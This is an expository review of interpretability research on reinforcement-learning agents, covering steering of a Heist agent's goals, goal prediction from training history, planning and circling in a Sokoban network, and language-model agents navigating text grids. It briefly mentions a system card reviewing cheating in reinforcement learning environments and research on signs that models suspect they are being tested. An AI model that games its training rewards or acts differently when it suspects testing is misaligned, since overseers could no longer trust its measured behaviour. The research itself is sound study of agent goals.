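|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem | 12.2% |
| conv1a | Best value found | Gem | 50% |

The agent more often failed to collect anything at extreme values, but it generally still found its way around. Steering vectors like those for the mouse were much less effective in this agent.

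It makes sense that navigation survives such a crude edit. Suppose a unit in the next layer receives the activations aᵢ with weights wᵢ and adds a constant b. After the edit, its total is

Σᵢ wᵢ(aᵢ + c) + b = Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ + b + c Σᵢ wᵢ.

The edit leaves the differences between places unchanged, so the network still receives a usable map of the maze. It changes only the unit's constant, by c times the sum of the unit's weights. With weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 and c = 4.8, the change is 1.92. The edit therefore resembles changing the thresholds of the next layer's units, although pooling and other steps between the layers complicate the real effect.

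The table also shows why it is difficult to know beforehand which value will lead the agent to which object, a problem the researchers acknowledge. Lowering the activations in conv4a leads the agent to the red key, as does raising them in conv2a. The researchers found the useful values by trying many.

They suggest that the red key is hard to steer towards because the agent has always collected it after the other keys. The gem, which the agent collects after all the keys, was easiest to reach by editing conv1a. They infer that an edit to such an early layer takes effect before the network has combined its information about the objects, and so bypasses the learned order.

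### Places still to visit

The researchers looked for the cause of these shifts by tracking channels through complete games. In several channels, the average activation jumped whenever the agent collected an object. In channel 18 of conv4a, it started at −12.6 and ended at −0.8.

Maps of the channel showed where the change came from. Activations were strongly negative in the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. When it collected an object, the activations around that object went to nearly zero. The researchers call this spatial gating. They interpret the negative values as marking places that still matter, and disappearing as the agent completes each part of the task.

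This would explain why raising conv4a sends the agent to the green key. Early in the game, much of the map is strongly negative. Adding 4.8 makes it look more like a later stage, when the blue key has gone and the green key is next. By the same reasoning, a larger increase should send the agent to the red key, but in conv4a the agent goes there when the activations are lowered. The researchers are unsure why and suggest some kind of wraparound. That could happen if a later step squares the activations, as some forms of pooling do, because −5 and 5 would then have the same effect.

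In a more direct test, the researchers erased the marks by setting the activations to zero in three arms of the cross-shaped maze and leaving the fourth alone. The walls and objects in the picture did not change, and the agent could still enter the three arms. It went to the unedited arm in every trial, for example to fetch the green key instead of the blue one. When the researchers shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the edited arms, whatever was in them.

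They removed channels from the edit one at a time and found that 13 of the 32 were enough to keep the agent out every time. Leaving out just one of these 13 could lower the success rate by up to 25 per cent.

This experiment also settles an ambiguity in the researchers' account. They describe the negative values both as marking where the agent still has to go and as suppressing the representation of later targets until their turn. If the values suppressed a target, setting them to zero should attract the agent to it. The agent stayed away, which fits only the first description.

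The sign of the activations may not matter. Setting an area to zero removes both the positive and negative values there, along with anything else those channels contain about the area. An agent that can't detect a key has no reason to walk towards it, just as the CoinRun agent hit buzzsaws when it could no longer detect them. Zeroing only the negative values, and then only the positive ones, would show which of them the agent needs. Another test would be to copy the negative values from an arm with an uncollected key to an empty arm, which should attract the agent there if negative values mark places to visit.

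### Reading the target and the direction

The researchers also trained linear probes on each layer to read the current target and the direction in which the agent should move.

| Probe accuracy | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

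They think the convolutional layers identify the target and the fully connected layers then turn it into a direction. Accuracy for the target falls in the later layers, which partly supports this. The results for direction are less clear, because direction is slightly easier to read from conv3a than from fc1, and accuracy in the best later layer is only 3.7 percentage points higher than in conv3a.

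The results for the first and last layers raise doubts about the probes. In conv1a, the probe for the whole layer did no better than guessing, yet five single channels identified blue keys with more than 90 per cent accuracy, another five did so for red keys and three for the gem. A linear probe can give every other channel a weight of zero, so it should be able to match the best single channel on the same question. Either training failed to find good weights for the whole-layer probe, or the single channels were tested on an easier question, such as whether or not the target was the blue key. If the blue key is the target a quarter of the time, always answering "no" is right 75 per cent of the time.

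The result for fc3 is just as odd. The network's final action probabilities determine where the agent goes, so the direction should be at least as easy to read from them as from earlier layers. Yet the researchers explain that both kinds of information collapse in fc3 as the network compresses them into those probabilities.

High accuracy in the middle layers doesn't reveal much about the agent's goals either. The picture shows which keys are left, and the order never changes, so a probe can predict the target from whether the blue key is still there. An untrained network would be a useful comparison, as it was for the hiders.

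### Why sparse autoencoders found no blue-key feature

Another possible explanation for the shared channels is that the Heist network represents each key with a different combination of channels, which researchers would miss if they examined one channel at a time. A network can represent more features than it has channels this way. Each channel then responds to several unrelated features, which researchers call polysemanticity.

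Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover such patterns. An autoencoder receives a list of activations a and calculates feature strengths z, then tries to rebuild a from them:

z = max(0, Ea + e) and â = Dz + d.

E and D are matrices, e and d are lists of constants, and each column of D is the pattern of channels that belongs to one feature. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ.

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activations. The second penalises active features, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each input from only a few of them. The researchers used four times as many features as channels, so a layer with 32 channels had 128 features, and applied the same autoencoder at every location. They trained five autoencoders for each of the layers conv3a and conv4a.

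When they replaced the network's activations with the rebuilt ones, the agent performed at 99.6 per cent of its original level with conv4a and 102 per cent with conv3a. But the features behaved much like the original channels. They responded to several objects at different strengths, and editing a single feature could redirect the agent with respect to more than one object.

The researchers take this as confirmation that the network represents the objects by strength. A small example shows why an autoencoder would not separate objects represented this way. Suppose two channels have activations of (6, 3) for the blue key, (4, 2) for the green key and (2, 1) for the red key. All three are multiples of (2, 1), so one feature with that pattern can rebuild them with strengths of 3, 2 and 1. Three separate features would need the same pattern and incur the same penalty, so creating them would not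 improve the training objective. If the green key produced (0, 4) instead, a separate feature would be useful because the key would need a different pattern.

But the features would also resemble the channels if the autoencoder had simply copied them, using one feature for each channel's positive values and another for its negative values. Copying takes only 64 of the 128 features and reconstructs the activations perfectly. Only the penalty on active features discourages it, so the result depends on how strong that penalty was. The nearly perfect reconstruction is what one would expect from a weak penalty. Repeating the training with stronger penalties would show whether separate features for the keys emerge before the agent's performance suffers.

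The contrast with the mouse's cheese channels may also be smaller than it seems. Cheese was the only object in the mouse's maze, so a channel that responded to any collectable object would have looked like a cheese channel. The Heist network also has dedicated detectors for single objects in its first layer. The researchers suggest that networks with several goals reuse channels, while networks with one goal can dedicate channels to it, but the two networks also differ in depth and in the levels they trained on.

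### When an edit goes outside the normal range

The researchers also edited one channel of conv4a at a single location and recorded which object the agent then pursued. Different ranges of values led the agent to different objects, which seems to support the idea that activation strength represents an object's identity. However, most of the values that worked were well above the 99.9th percentile of the channel's activations in normal play.

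Such an edit can work every time and still reveal little about how the agent normally chooses. Suppose a later unit outputs max(a − 10, 0), where a is an activation that never exceeds 8 in ordinary games. The unit's output is then always zero, so it plays no part in the agent's decisions, and training has not adjusted its effect on them. If someone sets a to 15, the unit outputs 5. If its outgoing weights happen to favour the green key, the edit will reliably send the agent to that key through a connection the agent never uses in ordinary games.

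Adding constants to whole layers has the same problem to a lesser degree. A shift of 4.8 is well within the range that channel 18's average covers during a game. But the edit shifts all the channels together at every location, including any channels that normally stay the same, whereas collecting a key mainly changes the area around it. The researchers acknowledge that the edit may not engage the process the agent normally uses to select a target.

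To imitate normal play more closely, researchers could use the agent's recorded activations to measure how much each of the 32 channels changes on average when the agent collects the blue key, then add those amounts instead of a single constant. If the shift works because it resembles a later stage of the game, adding the measured changes should redirect the agent at least as well.

Setting areas to zero is stronger evidence because the network itself produces values close to zero around a collected object. The researchers also didn't have to search for a value that worked, since both the value and its effect followed from the proposed mechanism. The edited map as a whole is still unusual, because the early layers have processed a key where the edited layer now has only zeros. But the later layers at least receive the kind of values they received in training.

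These results come from one game and one small network, and mostly from a single checkpoint. The researchers also found the negative areas in other checkpoints, but the roles of individual channels drifted during training, so the findings about channel 18 and the set of 13 apply to only one point in training.

An agent in a more varied game was harder to redirect. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* examined a network of about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a game of survival and crafting with many separate achievements. The researchers tried to find goals inside the network and change them, but failed. They found only reflexes specific to each goal, which they could partly redirect.

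### Predicting goals from training history

The Heist experiments examine the activations of an agent that has already been trained. Brown and Young, by contrast, tried to predict what an agent will pursue from its training history alone. Their agents kept valuing features of an earlier target.

Their agents moved through small mazes towards an object with a particular colour and shape. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps and had one target, sometimes with a second object that gave no reward. The researchers trained 298 agents, some in one stage and some in two. They then tested every agent for 100 episodes on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. These objects included one colour and two shapes that had never been targets. For each pair, they recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

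The agents mostly had consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young used three quarters of the object pairs to give each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. Excluding near ties, the scores predicted the preferred object in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs.

To predict these preferences from the training history, they assumed that an agent's behaviour depends on a list w of only 10 numbers. The value of an object is

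v = φ · Sw,

where φ lists the object's colour and shape, and S is a matrix that determines how easily agents learn about each feature and how learning about one affects another. The probability that the agent chooses an object is proportional to eᵛ, and reaching neither object counts as an option with v = 0.

The method then simulates training on these 10 numbers instead of on the network's 4.8 million parameters. In each stage, it adjusts w step by step to increase

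J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

Here p is the probability of reaching the target, and the second term stops p from rising all the way to 1. If the target is the only object, J is highest when v = 1/τ. The fitted τ was 0.698, which gives v = 1.43 and p = 81 per cent. Starting from w₀, the stage ends at

w = w₀ + (1/τ − φ · Sw₀) Sᵀφ / ‖Sᵀφ‖².

If w starts at zero and the agent trains on red crosses, the fitted values of S give a blue cross a value of about 0.90 and a red ring about 0.35. Faced with both, the agent should choose the blue cross 50 per cent of the time, the red ring 29 per cent and neither 21 per cent. This reflects the experiments, in which shape generally influenced the agents more than colour and crosses had the strongest influence.

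The formula also explains why old goals persist. A new stage changes w in only one direction, so whatever the agent learned in other directions remains. If the new target shares a feature with the old one, it already has some value, so the agent has less to learn. After the agent trains on red diamonds, a red cross has a value of 0.60. The second stage then has to add only 0.83 instead of 1.43, so the agent learns to value crosses about 58 per cent as much as it otherwise would. Brown and Young saw the same effect in their agents.

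The method has 57 adjustable numbers (55 in S, plus τ and the starting value of w), which are the same for all 298 agents. The table compares it with simpler predictors. The loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones, so lower is better. The last column covers the agents used for fitting and leaves out near ties.

| Predictor | Loss, agents used for fitting | Loss, other training histories | Preferred object correct |
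|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 | 0.153 | 87.7% |
| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 87.1% |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.207 | 77.3% |
| All three outcomes equally likely | 0.368 | 0.368 | – |

The loss barely rises for training histories that the method was not fitted to. The method also predicted agents with two stages fairly well after being fitted only to agents with one, with a loss of 0.185. Accuracy falls to 79.0 per cent when the researchers leave out episodes in which the agent reached neither object and rescale the rest. This is probably because more pairs then count as clear preferences, including some where the agent rarely reached anything.

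Earlier training matters, since the predictor that uses only the last stage does much worse. The order of the stages matters less. Ignoring it makes Brown and Young's method only slightly worse overall, although they found large effects of order when two targets shared a feature. They trained only one agent per history and used only one kind of network and maze, so the fitted values of S may not apply elsewhere.

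This approach offers a forecast before anyone trains the agent, so a developer could compare several training plans and avoid those likely to produce an unwanted goal. Activations are available only once the network exists. The approach also links a preference to its cause in training, which the Heist experiments can't do for the agent's preference for the blue key.

But it needs a large population of similar agents with known histories, whereas the Cape Town researchers needed only one agent and could change its target without retraining it. Brown and Young fitted the 10 numbers entirely to behaviour, so the numbers may not correspond to anything inside the network. A method that assigns each object a fixed value can describe an agent that always prefers blue keys, but not one whose target changes during an episode.

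Researchers could combine the two approaches by training several Heist agents with different key orders. If one agent had to collect the red key first, they could repeat the parallel rollout and check whether its activations for the red key resembled the original agent's activations for the red key or for the blue key. They would first have to match the channels of the two networks. Similar activations for the same colour would mean that the channels mainly register what an object looks like, while similar activations for the same place in the order would mean that they represent what the agent has to fetch next.

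## A Sokoban agent that plans and sometimes paces

The Heist agent's activations seem to mark the places it still has to visit, but not the route it will take. An agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban has activations that record its planned route, including the direction in which it will push each box. This agent sometimes walks in a circle before it touches any box, although every step reduces its reward. Evidence suggests that circling gives the network time to finish its plan. Researchers have read that plan from the activations, changed it and worked out much of how the network builds it.

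### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner can't be moved again, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the agent receives 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for each box it pushes off a target and 0.1 at every step.

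The agent uses a design that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2019. It has three recurrent convolutional layers, each with 32 channels on a grid that matches the board. The layers run three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The network has no built-in simulator of the game and no built-in search procedure like KataGo's. It has 1.29 million parameters and trained for two billion steps. It solves 99.3 per cent of new levels like those in training and 76.6 per cent of a harder set, the medium levels.

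### The same level with more computation

The DeepMind team had noticed that the agent solves more levels if it gets extra time at the start. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* investigates why by showing the network the opening position several times and discarding the moves it chooses. The paper calls these repetitions thinking steps. The weights, the level and the observation stay the same, so any change in play must come from the extra updates to the hidden state.

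Six thinking steps raised the agent's success rate on medium levels by 4.7 per cent. On the levels it could solve only with this extra time, the agent without thinking steps pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which earned a point but kept it from solving the level. More thinking isn't always better, since the agent solves one level with up to 16 thinking steps but fails it with 32 or more.

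In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own agent of the same design and tested how much thinking time it needs on different levels. They put one box and target at the entrance of a corridor and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point at once but blocks the corridor. With corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps respectively to solve at least half of the levels. This is consistent with information about the far end spreading along the corridor at a roughly constant speed.

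Circling could give the agent the same kind of time. In the medium levels, the agent circled back to the same place without touching a box 13,702 times, mostly starting within the first five steps. Training could easily have encouraged this. If we ignore discounting, a four-step circle loses the agent 0.4 points, so it raises the expected score if it increases the chance of earning the 10-point bonus by more than 4 percentage points.

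Six thinking steps removed about 75 per cent of the circles that the agent otherwise made in its first five steps. In a more direct test, the researchers waited until the agent was about to start a circle of N steps and gave it N thinking steps instead. In at least 60 per cent of levels, the agent's next 30 or more steps matched the path it would have taken after the circle. Thirty steps is the median solution length in the training levels. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), an earlier summary of the project, reports that 82 per cent of circles disappeared when the network got these thinking steps beforehand.

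The researchers also retrained the agent with an option to stand still. The penalty for moving was always 0.1 points, while the penalty for standing still ranged from 0.05 to 0.1. The agent stood still more often when the penalty for doing so was smaller, but the total time it spent circling or standing still hardly changed. If the circles were just navigation errors, a smaller penalty for standing still should not have reduced them. However, the share of levels solved fell from about 70 to 60 per cent, so the retrained agents were not equally good.

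Once a level has become unsolvable, the agent often circles until time runs out. These circles have nothing to do with planning, so the researchers excluded from this comparison any circles after the last successful box placement.

### Reading a plan from each square

To see whether the extra time improves a plan, researchers first had to find one. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two things about every square:

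- whether the agent will step onto it again, and from which direction
- whether the agent will push a box off it again, and in which direction

Each probe outputs up, down, left, right or never. The correct answers come from what the agent did in the rest of the episode. The smallest probes receive only the 32 activations at the square being classified, while larger ones receive those in the 3-by-3 patch around it. For comparison, the researchers trained the same probes on the raw observation.

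The correct answer for most squares is "never", so the table gives the F1 score averaged over the five answers, which counts rare answers as much as common ones.

| Prediction | Probe input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's moves | One square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's moves | 3-by-3 patch | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box pushes | One square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
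| Box pushes | 3-by-3 patch | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The raw observation of one square shows only what is on that square, so it is a weak baseline. The 3-by-3 patch is a stronger one, but the network's activations still do far better. The larger patch also helps the activations much less than it helps the raw observations, which suggests that the network stores its plan for a square mostly at that square.

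Bush and colleagues also looked for a plan in the form of a list of moves by training probes on whole layers to predict the agent's action 1 to 10 steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many parameters as the one-square probes but only slightly outperformed probes on the raw observation. The network's plan therefore seems to resemble a map with arrows more than a list of moves.

The arrows change as the network computes. During five thinking steps (15 ticks), the probes' predictions became more accurate in all three layers. In the examples that Bush and colleagues drew, several routes grew at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Some routes led to a dead end or sent two boxes to the same target, and the network later replaced them. It also found new routes when the researchers added a wall after the start. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it changed its plan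 in only three of the five examples.

The FAR.AI researchers used similar probes to examine the plan when the agent starts to circle. They compared each step in a circle with a step at the same point in another episode where the agent was not circling. On hard levels, the probe for box pushes had an F1 score of 51.1 per cent at the start of a circle and 68.1 per cent at the comparison steps, so the agent circles when its plan is unusually poor.

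The plan also improved faster during circles, by 0.96 percentage points per step compared with 0.60. This is weaker evidence, because a poor plan has more room to improve. Matching the steps by plan quality as well as time would have controlled for this. A step in a circle gives the network no more ticks than any other step, so the main benefit of circling is probably that the agent doesn't move a box before the plan is finished.

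### Editing the plan

Bush and colleagues added a probe's weights for one answer, such as "left", to the activations at a square, which should make the network treat that answer as part of its plan. They tested this on 200 levels where the agent could take a short or a long path, and on 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short option. The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short option and the weights for a direction at the start of the long one, and counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level the long way.

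| Edited layer | Agent takes long path | Same edit with random weights | Box takes long route | Same edit with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, so part of the effect in the first two layers may come from disrupting the short route. The trained probes still did much better, especially in layer 3. After an edit, the arrows elsewhere on the board also changed to form the longer route, which suggests that the network had built a new plan around the edit.

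On a second set of 200 corridor levels, the agent solved none without thinking steps and most with them. When Bush and colleagues left out the thinking steps but edited in an arrow showing the agent stepping into the corridor, the agent solved levels that it otherwise failed. Supplying part of the finished plan could thus replace some of the computation that normally produces it.

These levels were built for the purpose, and edits work less well in ordinary play. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports that, on hard levels, edits using a probe for box pushes changed the next push as intended 49.3 per cent of the time. Edits using a probe for the agent's own moves worked only 7.1 per cent of the time. If any of the three other directions counts as a success, the figures rise to 82.5 and 20.7 per cent. The researchers edited only one square at a time, so the rest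 of the board still contained the old plan. When they stopped editing, the agent usually went back to a better route.

### How a path grows from square to square

Probes may not be needed. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and found that many directly represent a direction. If a channel for "box right" is strongly active at a square, the agent will push a box right from there. They identified 59 such path channels, including 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37, some represent targets or the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

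To test these labels, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps, but let the network recalculate their values from the previous observation. This keeps the activations closer to normal than setting them to zero would. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent when they erased the 59 path channels this way, and by 10.5 per cent when they erased the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels, to match the size of the other group, still lowered the share by 41.3 per cent.

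Editing path channels redirected the agent more reliably than editing with probes. The success rate was 86.3 per cent for box pushes, compared with 82.5 per cent with probes, and 53.2 per cent for the agent's own moves, compared with 20.7 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

The researchers examined the network's weights to find out how it fills these channels. The first filters activate path channels next to boxes and targets. Other filters copy that activation to the next square, moving forward from a box along a possible push or backward from a target. Weaker filters turn the path by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. The network therefore tends to extend a path straight and turns when it can't continue.

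Walls produce negative activations. The same filters carry these back along a path, which erases the dead end and lets another route grow. In tests on 512 levels, the researchers made these negative values positive. This stopped the neighbouring part of the path from fading in 85.1 per cent of cases for channels that represent moves more than about 10 steps away, and in 48.9 per cent for channels that represent nearer moves. With both kinds of channel, the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times.

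When two routes compete for the next push from a square, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the strongest stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, the network normally settled on one within two steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

This account also explains why the network fails on zigzag levels of 16 by 16 squares or more, however many thinking steps it gets. The network can process boards larger than those in training if researchers replace its fixed-size last layers with a small probe that reads the next action. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path fades as it grows. If each copy has 0.9 times the activation of the one before, about 35 per cent is left after 10 squares and only 4 per cent after 30. Making the weights 1.2 times larger would raise the factor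 to 1.08, so the path would no longer fade. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. Larger factors can make the activations chaotic, because the network can no longer erase wrong paths.

The way paths grow also affects which one the network chooses. The researchers started it with two partial routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long when complete and the other 7. With two squares missing from each, the network chose the longer route. It chose the shorter one when the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one still two. The network seems to choose a route that connects early, even if it isn't the shortest. In ordinary levels, the route that connects early is usually also the shortest, because all routes start from nothing and grow at a similar speed.

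Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four other networks that they trained from different random weights. Later work shows that the timing of planning can vary. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared Sokoban networks of different depths by probing for the agent's future moves. A shallower network completed less of its plan in one update but caught up over the next few moves, and it solved almost as many levels. *Looped Actor* (2026) used tasks that include Sokoban levels to test agents that can repeat part of their computation and then halt. Such an agent can compute for longer without moving, so it would be a good one to check for circling.

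### How well does this explain the circling?

The Sokoban studies identify a specific internal variable, the planned direction at each square. Researchers can read it, change it and predict the effect on the agent's moves. They have also linked it to the agent's odd circling, which starts when the plan is poor and mostly disappears when the network gets time to improve it. The work on the runner and KataGo did not go as far, because researchers did not find the activations behind the runner's falls or edit the suspicious channels in KataGo.

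The evidence linking the plan to circling is still less direct than the evidence linking it to box pushes, because thinking steps update the whole hidden state, not only the path channels. The network may also have learned to delay for its first few updates regardless of the plan, and thinking steps would then use up that delay. Plan quality is low at the start of circles, which counts against this explanation, because a fixed delay wouldn't depend on the plan. Researchers could test whether the plan reduces circling by saving the path channels after six thinking steps and copying only those into the network at the start of the same level. If circling fell by about as much as it does with thinking steps, the plan itself would be responsible.

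It is also unclear what makes the agent start circling. A probe for whether it was circling had an F1 score of 31.0 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent for always answering yes, so the network doesn't seem to represent this clearly. The agent may follow one half-finished path until another becomes stronger. In one level with two equally good routes, it took three steps to the right, came back and went left. The experiment with standing still suggests that training favours the delay, but the delay could have begun as this kind of switching between paths.

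In all of these studies, the researchers chose what to look for. Bush and colleagues tested directions because they expected a planning agent to need them, and their probes would have missed a plan in an unexpected form. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled the channels by hand. Their automatic method recovered the box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7 per cent.

The two FAR.AI papers also disagree about whether the network searches, that is, compares possible plans by their value. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* found no sign of separate values for competing plans and concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search. Taufeeque and colleagues later argued that the path activations work somewhat like values, and called the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The competition between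 paths supports a loose version of this claim. But the network chose the 13-square route, which shows that these activations don't measure how much reward a plan would earn.

Sokoban is also unusually easy to study this way. The network is small, and its channels have the same layout as the board, so it is clear where to look for the plan for a given square. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a network without memory and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

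The account is incomplete even in Sokoban. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and returns to the first, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also alter its plan for no apparent reason. In one level, the agent never stops trying to put two boxes on the same target, although it has resolved the same conflict in other levels.

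## Language-model agents in grid worlds, web pages and safety tests

Unlike the Sokoban network, a language model has no channels laid out like a board where researchers can look for a plan. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, and every layer produces a row of activations for each token. It becomes an agent when software describes a situation to it in text and carries out the action it writes in reply. Researchers have used the activations of such agents to estimate where a goal is in a maze, predict errors and find signs that a model suspects it is being tested. They have had more trouble showing which activations determine what the agents do, partly because two texts rarely differ in only one respect.

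### Agents that learn from text first

Most of the game agents started with random weights and learned everything from play. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They then train it to follow instructions and often use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, finished tasks or replies that people prefer. The model receives its task after training, in a prompt, such as an instruction to find the exit of a maze. The maze mouse instead learned to look for cheese during training, because finding it earned reward.

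All the models discussed here were trained partly with reinforcement learning. OpenAI used it to teach GPT-OSS-20B, the model in the grid-world study below, to reason and use tools. Alibaba used it in the later stages of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in the web study. Neither study trained its model further on the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes pretraining followed by further training, and reviews cheating in the reinforcement learning environments.

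Two further differences affect comparisons between runs. The software puts earlier steps back into the prompt, so a language model's memory of an episode is mostly that text, and matching two histories means matching two long texts. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning becomes part of the input, so the activations just before the action reflect both the reasoning and the situation.

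### Walking through a maze made of text

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. At every step, the prompt showed the whole grid with one token per square, and the model chose up, down, left or right. The researchers avoided grids with hidden squares because language models handled them badly. Even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model in late 2025, retraced its steps and walked towards known dead ends.

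The agent made 10 attempts at each of 10 generated grids for every combination of five sizes and six wall densities. The densities ranged from an open floor to a full maze with only one route between any two squares. The share of moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97.3 per cent on 7-by-7 grids to 78.7 per cent on 15-by-15 grids, and from 100 per cent on grids without walls to 66.6 per cent in full mazes.

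These figures depend on both what the agent is trying to do and how well it can do it. To separate the two, the researchers altered the grids without changing their difficulty, by reflecting, rotating or transposing each grid, or by swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. The maze mouse would have failed this test, because it does much worse when the cheese is far from the top-right corner.

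Keys affected the agent's behaviour more. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time. It reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key (71.4 against 75.5 per cent).

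Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. But the prompt could also be responsible, since it explains at length how keys work and stresses that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. Removing those instructions from the grids without doors would test whether the prompt contributes. The Heist agent also fetched keys it didn't need, but it had learned to do this from the game's reward.

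### A blurred map and a short plan

To find out what the model represents about the grid, Arghal and colleagues recorded activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, just before the model starts to reason. They trained probes that take these activations and a square's coordinates and predict what is on the square: the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or padding outside the grid. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe classified 39.1 per cent of squares correctly, and a small neural network with 1,024 hidden units classified 75.7 per cent correctly.

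The researchers conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly. This doesn't follow, because the linear probe could not have drawn such a map from any activations. For each possible answer c, it calculates a score

s_c = w_c · h + u_c x + v_c y + b_c,

where h is the row of activations and x and y are the coordinates. Within one grid, h is the same for every square, so the score can only rise or fall steadily across the grid. Choosing the highest score divides the grid into at most five regions with straight edges, one per answer, which can't represent scattered walls. A separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test. The neural network also needs a stricter baseline, such as the same network with only the coordinates and the size of the grid, because the outer walls are easy to guess.

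The better probe found most agents and goals, but it often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model's own map is blurred. Their training method may also contribute, because they repeated examples of the rarer answers until all answers were equally common. Suppose a grid has 60 open squares and one goal, and a certain square has a 5 per cent chance of being the goal, given the activations. After the rebalancing, each goal example counts 60 times, so the probe's estimate becomes 0.05 × 60 / (0.05 × 60 + 0.95) = 76 per cent, and it marks the square as the goal. The rebalancing has less effect on the single most likely position, which was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids.

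The accuracy of the map decoded by the probes fell from about 75 per cent before the model reasoned to 60 per cent just after, while the next move became easier to predict. The researchers trained another network to predict the agent's next 10 moves all at once. It predicted the first move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5 per cent of the time from those after it. The earlier activations worked better for plans of five moves or more, but accuracy was low, at 7.3 per cent for five moves in a row.

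Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1 per cent of the time, but it is a weak baseline because routes often continue in a straight line. The Sokoban researchers compared their probes with ones trained on the raw observation, and the same comparison here would show how much of the plan the model has worked out. Predicting the first move after reasoning correctly two thirds of the time is also less impressive than it looks. By then the model has usually chosen a move and written it down, so its choice is almost certain, and the predictor misses much of that information.

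### When the moves and the map disagree

If an agent's map is wrong, a bad move may still be reasonable given that map. Arghal and colleagues therefore took the most likely positions of the agent and the goal from the decoded map, worked out the best moves for those positions, and compared them with what the agent did.

| Grids | Moves that are best in the real grid | Moves that are best on the decoded map | Mistakes that fit the decoded map |
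|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Few walls (density 0.2) | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| More walls (density 0.6) | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| Full maze (density 1) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

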